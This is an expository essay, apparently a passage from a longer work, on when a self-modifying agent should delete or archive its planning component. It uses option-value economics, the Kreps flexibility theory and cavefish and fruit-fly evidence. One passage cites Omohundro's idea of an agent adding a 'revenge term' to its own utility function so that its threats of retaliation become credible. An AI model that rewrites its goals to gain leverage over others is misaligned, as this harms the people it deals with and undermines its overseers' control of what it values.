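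Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a condition for improvement that an agent can check. A harness is everything around a language model that turns it into an agent, including its prompts, code and tools. An agent that rewrites its harness usually works from its failures, and may break things that used to work. Let Z be the agent's present failure rate and δ the average size of the change, up or down, in its performance on tasks it used to get right. Let L be the amount that its formerly failed tasks add to its overall score. The overall improvement is then at least

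L − (1 − Z) · δ.

Suppose the courier's rule fails on 15% of deliveries, and a new version changes its success rate on the other 85% by 2 percentage points on average. If all those changes were for the worse, they would lower the overall success rate by 0.85 × 0.02 = 0.017. To be sure of an overall gain, the courier needs L above 0.017, so its success rate on the formerly failed deliveries must rise by more than 11 percentage points.

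The courier can only estimate these quantities, so Cai and colleagues subtract a margin for error and accept a change only if the result is still positive. The guaranteed gains add up over many changes, and the probability that this total guarantee fails is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the tests. With a 0.5% chance of error per test, ten tests give at least 95% confidence. After 200 tests the sum reaches 100% and the bound no longer guarantees anything, so an agent that plans to keep changing itself needs stricter tests from the start. It also needs new reference data after each change it adopts.

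Their rule stops confirming improvements before the agent is perfect. Suppose each task either succeeds or fails, the rule allows a δ of 0.05, and measurement error takes off another 0.02. Once the agent fails on fewer than about 6.7% of tasks, the possible gain is too small to outweigh the losses the rule allows for. Measuring a new version's actual losses, instead of assuming the worst, lets the agent improve further. But the remaining improvements keep shrinking, and smaller improvements take more tests to confirm. Cai and colleagues prove that, for a fixed failure rate, halving the agent's distance from a perfect score at least doubles the minimum number of test runs in the worst case. With their own method, roughly four times as many tasks and four times as many runs on each are enough, or about 16 times as many runs in total.

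They tried a rule of this kind on DS-1000, a collection of data-science programming problems. A language model proposed 288 changes to its harness. The original validation, which used 48 tasks for each group of proposals, accepted only two of the 288. In later, more thorough tests, between 26% and 39% of the proposals appeared to meet the target, depending on how the model had generated them. One rejected proposal improved performance on the later test problems by at least 5.6 percentage points. The estimates are rough because each used only three runs per task, but they suggest that strict testing on a small budget rejects many useful changes.

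This is a serious difficulty for an agent trying to save computation. The courier would need about 4,900 test deliveries to measure a rule's accuracy to within 1 percentage point. If each check cost 2, the test would cost 9,800. A rule that is 1 point more accurate is worth only 0.1 more per delivery, so the courier would need 98,000 deliveries to recover the cost. It would do better to spend its testing budget on changes that could bring a large gain or serious harm, and leave the rest of its procedure as it is.

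## Removing deliberation for good, and the value of keeping the option

The courier can check a rule only while it has a planner to compare the rule with. If it deletes the planner, it may not be able to get it back. No test the courier runs today can settle whether the deletion would be a mistake, because that depends on what happens later. Waiting might settle it, because the courier learns more about its city with every delivery. Economists faced the same problem when they asked whether to build on wild land.

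### The value of deciding later

A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still dam it next year, but once it builds the dam, it can't get the wild valley back. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that this asymmetry gives preservation an extra value, which they called quasi-option value. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. It arises only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and the delay brings a chance to learn.

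Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument for two periods, and it carries over directly to a planner. Let B₁ be the agent's benefit in the first period and B₂ its benefit in the second, which depends on something it learns in between. If the agent deletes its planner now, it can expect

B₁(delete) + E[ B₂(delete) ].

If it keeps the planner for the first period, it can choose again once it knows more, so it can expect

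B₁(keep) + E[ max{ B₂(keep), B₂(delete) } ].

An agent might overlook the chance to learn and settle its second-period choice today by comparing averages. It would then value keeping the planner at only

B₁(keep) + max{ E[B₂(keep)], E[B₂(delete)] }.

The quasi-option value is the amount this leaves out:

E[ max{ B₂(keep), B₂(delete) } ] − max{ E[B₂(keep)], E[B₂(delete)] }.

The value of keeping the option is never negative, because choosing after learning is at least as good on average as choosing before. Good's theorem rests on the same inequality. The result holds even if the agent doesn't dislike risk. Fisher concedes that comparing averages in this way may seem irrational, but says that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts have done it.

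The "quasi" in "quasi-option value" distinguishes the idea from an older one called "option value", which comes from risk aversion and can be negative. Fisher drops the prefix, and "option value" has become a common name for the newer idea too.

Fisher also shows that this option value is formally the same as the one Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck describe for business investment. Suppose a factory costs 800 to build and makes one item a year. The item sells for 100 this year, and next year its price will change permanently to either 150 or 50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected profit of 100 + 1,000 − 800 = 300. A firm that waits a year will build only if the price rises, for a profit of 850. Waiting is thus worth 0.5 × 850 / 1.1, or about 386, today. The firm should wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

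Waiting has value only if the firm learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. A courier that deletes its planner can no longer act on what it learns about traffic, and keeping the planner doesn't help if the courier never checks the traffic.

### When the courier should delete its planner

Suppose the courier has already adopted its ring-road rule and can't tell hard deliveries from easy ones. It has two periods of 100 deliveries ahead and doesn't discount the future. Upkeep for the planner is 0.2 per delivery. If the courier could tell which deliveries were hard, using the planner only on those would be worth more than its upkeep, so the courier would have little reason to delete it.

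Between the two periods, the traffic changes with probability q. If it changes, the rule is right only half the time, so it is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 per delivery, while the planner is still worth 7.5 before upkeep. We assume for now that the courier finds out immediately whether the traffic has changed, and that no simple rule suits the new traffic.

| Plan | First period | Second period, no change | Second period, after a change | Expected total |
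|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the planner throughout | 820 | 820 | 730 | 1,640 − 90q |
| Delete it now | 840 | 840 | 490 | 1,680 − 350q |
| Keep it for the first period, then decide | 820 | 840 | 730 | 1,660 − 110q |

If the courier must either keep the planner throughout or delete it now, keeping it is better when 260q exceeds 40, or when q is above 15.4%. If the courier can wait until the second period to delete it, keeping it for the first period is better when 240q exceeds 20, or when q is above 8.3%.

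At q = 10%, keeping the planner throughout is worth 1,631, deleting it now 1,645, and waiting 1,649. A courier that considered only the first two plans would delete its planner when it should have waited. The quasi-option value is 1,649 − 1,631 = 18, which is the 90% chance that the traffic won't change multiplied by the 20 in upkeep that the courier would then save by deleting the planner.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that this quantity differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole, though the two are related by a bound. A courier that expected to learn nothing about the traffic would delete its planner now and get 1,645, so finding out about the traffic improves its result by only 4, not 18. Hanemann adds that some of his conclusions need modifying when the choice is a matter of degree. That would apply to a courier that could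 delete part of its planner, such as its maps of the suburbs.

A gain of 4 in 1,649 is tiny, but it grows with the number of decisions ahead. If the second period had 1,000 deliveries, having a planner after a change would be worth 2,400 more than not having one. The courier should then wait whenever q is above 0.83%, since waiting still adds only 20 in upkeep during the first period.

An agent that can always postpone the deletion may keep postponing it. Suppose the courier faces ten periods of 100 deliveries, with a 10% chance that traffic changes before each new period. It should keep its planner through the first nine periods. If traffic still hasn't changed by the start of the tenth, it should delete the planner, because no further change can occur. At every earlier point, the expected benefit of having the planner if traffic changes outweighs one more period of upkeep.

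These results depend heavily on how soon the courier notices a change. Suppose that in the two-period case it takes 20 deliveries to notice one and, until then, follows the rule and keeps the planner. The expected total for waiting falls to 1,656 − 158q, and waiting is better than deleting now only if q is above 12.5%. At q = 10%, the courier should delete the planner now after all. If it would never notice a change, keeping the planner throughout would lose 40 in upkeep and gain nothing.

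The assumption that no simple rule suits the new traffic, by contrast, understates the value of waiting. If the planner could help the courier make a good new rule for 50, the second period after a change would be worth 840 − 50 = 790 instead of 730. With immediate detection, the courier should then wait whenever q is above 6.7%.

### Changes the courier can't foresee

The calculation requires the courier to know what kind of change might occur and how likely it is, but a planner may be most useful in situations that the courier could not have listed beforehand. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices that may reflect this kind of uncertainty. In his model, a person chooses a set of options and later picks one option from it. The person has a preference for flexibility if they always consider a set at least as good as any of its subsets.

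A set of options can also be worth more than any single option in it. Suppose the courier is choosing what to have available for a second period of 100 deliveries, with q at 30% and upkeep ignored. The rule alone is worth 735 on average and the planner alone 750. Having both is worth 0.7 × 840 + 0.3 × 750 = 813, because the courier can wait to see which it needs. If the courier were certain which it would want later, having both would be worth no more to it than having the better one alone.

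Kreps proves that, under a further consistency condition, such a person chooses as if maximising

V(A) = Σ max u(a, s), summed over the states s, with each maximum taken over the options a in the set A.

The states are possible future tastes or circumstances. The person doesn't have to be able to describe them, since Kreps infers them from choices among sets. Kreps later reinterpreted the model as one of unforeseen contingencies. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends the model and shows that the person's choices determine the set of possible future preferences essentially uniquely.

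This makes it coherent for an agent to keep a planner without being able to name the emergency it is for. It doesn't determine how much upkeep the agent should accept. The theorems describe someone whose preferences between sets are already settled, while the courier is still working out what to prefer. An appeal to the unforeseen could also justify keeping every component forever. The courier could roughly estimate q from how often it has been surprised before. If its old rules had failed in three of the last 60 periods for reasons it had not considered, 5% would be a reasonable starting point.

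### When a free planner is still worth deleting

If upkeep were zero, keeping the planner would be worth 1,680 − 90q and deleting it 1,680 − 350q. Deletion would never be better, and the two would be equal only if the traffic were certain not to change. This is because the courier can always ignore the planner, which is also the reasoning behind Good's theorem. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent never gains by deleting a planner that has no upkeep.

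One of those assumptions is that the agent will correctly use what it has learned. Suppose the courier expects to consult its planner on every delivery in the second period, whether or not the traffic has changed. Keeping the planner is then worth 820 + 730 = 1,550, and deleting it is better unless q is above 37%. If the traffic doesn't change, keeping the planner is worth 130 less than deleting it. Upkeep accounts for 40 of that, and the other 90 comes from overuse and would remain even if the planner needed no upkeep.

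An agent might have good reason to distrust its later deliberation. Someone could feed it false traffic reports, or a series of slightly mistaken self-modifications could leave it with a worse planner than it has now. But the agent has to use its present deliberation to decide whether to delete its ability to deliberate, so this distrust supports deletion only if its present deliberation is more reliable than its later deliberation will be. An agent that distrusts both has no good basis for a permanent change.

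The agent can often deal with the problem by restricting the planner. For example, the courier could allow itself to plan only when a road is closed. Dekel and colleagues allow for mixed cases like this, in which an agent wants flexibility in some contingencies and commitment in others. Someone on a diet might want a restaurant with many main courses and no desserts.

Deletion can also be worthwhile as a commitment towards others, even for an agent that trusts its own judgement completely. Suppose the courier often meets rival vans at a single-lane bridge. A van that gives way loses 1, and if neither gives way, each loses 10 in the jam. If a rival keeps coming, the courier's planner will choose to give way. Rivals who know this will always keep coming, so the courier loses 1 at every meeting.

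If the courier had no planner and a fixed rule never to give way, rivals who knew this would give way. The courier would gain 1 per meeting by being unable to reconsider. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that having information doesn't change the situation the agent faces, but here having a planner changes how the rivals behave.

The gain depends on whether the rivals know about the deletion. A rival who doesn't know will still expect the courier to give way, and the two will jam the bridge. Deletion is worthwhile only if more than 90% of the rivals know, because below that share the courier loses more than 1 per meeting to jams on average. If the rivals delete their planners too, every meeting ends in a jam.

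The agent may also be able to commit itself by changing its goal. Omohundro acknowledges that some exceptional systems will want to modify their utility functions. In later work he describes a system that adds a "revenge term", which makes it retaliate against attackers even at a loss to itself. If it can prove to others that it has this term, its threats become credible. Credibility is also a problem for promises, because others have little reason to believe an agent that will break its word as soon as doing so serves its goal.

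None of these cases clearly requires the agent to delete its whole planner. The courier could lock in a rule for the bridge and keep planning everywhere else. That would have the same effect on rivals, provided they could verify that the planner had no control at the bridge. The main argument for deleting the whole planner is that this may be easier to verify.

### Why a deletion is hard to undo

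If a courier deletes its planner and later needs it, the courier has to notice that something is wrong and then rebuild the planner, and it may not be able to do either without one.

A courier that takes the ring road doesn't learn how long the river road would have taken. Suppose a new bridge makes the river road ten minutes faster. Trips on the ring road take as long as before, so the courier's records show no sign of the improvement. A planner that models both roads could reveal the difference as soon as someone added the bridge to its map. Without a planner, the courier would have to try the river road from time to time to discover the change, and its rule gives it no reason to.

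The courier may notice the problem anyway if its deliveries become slow enough. Rebuilding is then harder than making the first rule was, because the courier used a planner to make that rule and can't recover the planner from it. In Abram Demski's terms, the rule is a ceiling, and the planner's model of the traffic is the floor that the courier built it on.

The courier could still learn a new rule by experiment. Suppose the better road depends on whether it is raining, whether it is rush hour and whether it is a weekend, which gives eight kinds of delivery. Trying both roads ten times for each kind takes 160 deliveries. If the old rule is now right only half the time, the experiment does no worse than following it, because trying both roads equally often also picks the better one half the time. But the second period lasts only 100 deliveries, so the experiment would not finish. It also requires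 the ability to design an experiment and compare the results, which the courier may have deleted along with the planner.

### Degrees of reversibility

Most deletions fall somewhere between perfectly reversible and completely final. A courier could move its planner to an archive that takes little upkeep, as AERA does with the models it has compiled. It could keep a compressed copy that works but runs slowly. Or it could delete the planner and count on its manufacturer to install another.

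The table uses illustrative figures to compare these arrangements over the same two periods, assuming any change in traffic is detected immediately. Upkeep is counted per delivery in the first period. If the traffic doesn't change, the courier deletes whatever it has left at the start of the second.

| Arrangement | Upkeep | After a change | Value at q = 1% | Value at q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
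| Planner ready to use | 0.2 | Uses it immediately | 1,658.9 | 1,649.0 |
| Slow copy | 0.05 | Plans at 3 per delivery instead of 2 | 1,673.1 | 1,655.5 |
| Archive | 0.02 | Loses 30 by restoring it | 1,676.6 | 1,664.0 |
| Outside restorer | 0 | Loses 100 by having it restored, with an 80% chance that this is possible | 1,677.6 | 1,656.2 |
| Permanent deletion | 0 | Follows the old rule | 1,676.5 | 1,645.0 |

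At q = 10%, archiving the planner is worth 15 more than keeping it ready to use and 19 more than deleting it permanently. The earlier choice between keeping and deleting the planner did not include this best option. On these figures, archiving is better than deleting whenever q is above about 1%, and keeping the planner ready to use is better than archiving only when q is above 60%.

An archive is less useful when the agent can't wait. The table uses a fixed loss of 30 for restoring the planner. But if the courier needs the planner to avoid a flooded road in the next minute, a copy that takes an hour to load is no better than no copy. A copy that runs slowly has a similar weakness. The agent might therefore keep the parts it would need in an emergency ready to use and archive the rest.

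An archived planner can also go out of date. Its map will show the streets as they were when the planner was stored, and the courier may have since replaced the hardware the planner ran on. Occasional updates and test runs would prevent this, but they add to the upkeep. The courier must also keep a record that the archive exists and some way to detect when to open it. A small monitor that counts late deliveries might be enough, though it would miss changes that don't affect delivery times.

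Relying on someone else moves the upkeep to them, which makes sense when one manufacturer can store a single planner for 1,000 couriers. But the manufacturer may close, charge more once the courier has no alternative, or install a planner with a different goal. An outsider can also help only if someone notices the need. The 80% in the table has to account for all of these risks.

A deletion that is easy to undo is also a poor commitment. Rivals at the bridge have little reason to give way to a courier that could restore its planner in a minute. An agent that deletes its planner to influence others may have to destroy the archive too, and lose the protection it offers.

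### Deleting models but not the planner

Omohundro's deliberative agent has too little memory to store the best actions for every world it might face, so it starts with a compact model of each world. Once it discovers which world it is in, it deletes the other models, which were part of what it used to deliberate, and uses the memory to expand the remaining one.

The courier with 1,000 units of memory can do the same. It started with a 200-unit planner and maps of ten cities at 50 units each. When it learns which city it is in, it can delete the other nine maps. The planner and one map then take 250 units, which leaves 750 for storing routes. A complete table of the best routes takes 1,000 units, so the courier can store three quarters of it.

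To store the final quarter of the routes, it would have to delete the map and the planner too. If it has stored the most common routes first, that quarter contains the rarest ones, which it can work out when it needs them. Deleting nine maps therefore frees a lot of memory for routes it uses often, and deleting the planner as well would free a little more for routes it hardly ever uses.

Omohundro's agent loses nothing by deleting its models of other worlds, because its own world is fixed. This corresponds to a q of zero in the courier's calculation. The deletion would be much riskier for a courier whose employer might send it to another city.

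Whether the agent has identified its world correctly also matters. Suppose the courier is 99% sure which city it is in, and it would lose 5 on each of its next 1,000 deliveries with the wrong map. Deleting the other maps now has an expected loss of 0.01 × 5,000 = 50. If ten more deliveries would make the courier certain of its city, and the memory freed by deleting the maps is worth 0.1 per delivery, waiting loses only 10 × 0.1 = 1.

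### Blind fish and slow learners

Animals have also lost capacities that take a lot of energy to maintain. The Mexican tetra, a small fish, has an eyed form in surface rivers and eyeless forms in caves. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) calculated that the surface fish's eyes and optic tectum, a part of the brain that processes vision, account for 15% of resting metabolism in a 1-gram fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram fish. The share falls because the eyes and brain grow more slowly than the rest of the body.

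Upkeep can therefore be a heavy burden for a small agent and a light one for a larger agent with the same capacity. There may be other savings. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014), in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, found that surface fish use more oxygen during what would be daytime, even in constant darkness, and that cavefish don't. When each form was in its natural light conditions, lacking this rhythm saved the cavefish 27% of their energy.

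These figures show how much energy the fish could save by losing their eyes, but they don't prove that this is why they lost them. The physiologist Nicolas Rohner says in Knowable Magazine's *How the cavefish lost its eyes* that most researchers now agree that losing unneeded eyes must have some advantage. The review *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* is more cautious. It finds some experimental support for the energy explanation but points out that few studies have checked whether food is scarce in the tetra's caves, and one experienced observer doubted that it was.

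A different cavefish suggests that a capacity can disappear even when losing it saves nothing important. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes a fish that senses its surroundings with an electric field. Generating the field can take up to a quarter of the fish's energy. The cave form produces strong fields, so it probably has plenty of food, yet it has lost its eyes. Damaging mutations probably built up because blindness no longer did any harm. An agent's planner could deteriorate in the same way if nobody ran or repaired it.

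Fruit flies provide evidence about learning, which is closer to deliberation than sight is. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) kept populations of flies for 51 generations in conditions designed to favour those that learned well. In a follow-up, *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2003) compared the improved learners with control populations and found that they had consistently become worse competitors.

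The ability to learn therefore seems to reduce fitness even when it isn't used, much as upkeep does. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, separately examined the loss from using the ability by comparing flies that repeatedly had to learn with genetically similar flies that did not. An agent's planner has the same two kinds of penalties, which in the courier's case are 0.2 for upkeep and 2 for each use.

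The trade-off also appears when selection favours traits other than learning. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that flies from long-lived populations had almost 40% lower learning ability early in life, a difference that disappeared with age. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies that had adapted to poor food also became worse learners. These results support the idea that limited resources can favour less learning, though a gene that affects both traits could produce the same pattern without a direct trade-off between them.

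The animal cases are evidence that upkeep can matter enough to remove a capacity, but not that removing it was wise. A mutation spreads if its carriers leave more offspring under present conditions. If blind fish do slightly better in a dark cave, blindness can spread even if the cave roof is certain to collapse in 100 generations and let in the light. Selection works as if q were zero unless past changes were frequent enough to favour lineages that kept the capacity. An agent deciding whether to remove a capacity, however, can give weight to a change that neither it nor its ancestors have experienced.

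Selection, however, acts on many populations at once, and they don't all lose the same thing, so what one loses may be restored from another. A lone courier that erases its only planner has no such backup. Science News' *Loss of vision meant energy savings for cavefish* notes that some tetras still have eyes and flourish above ground, and that cave populations can interbreed with them. Different cave populations have also lost their eyes through mutations in different genes, so one may carry working versions of genes that another has lost. Even the blind fish keep part of the programme for building an eye. According to BrainFacts' *How the Blind Cavefish Lost Its Sight* (2021), their embryos start to develop eyes, which break down by the fifth day.
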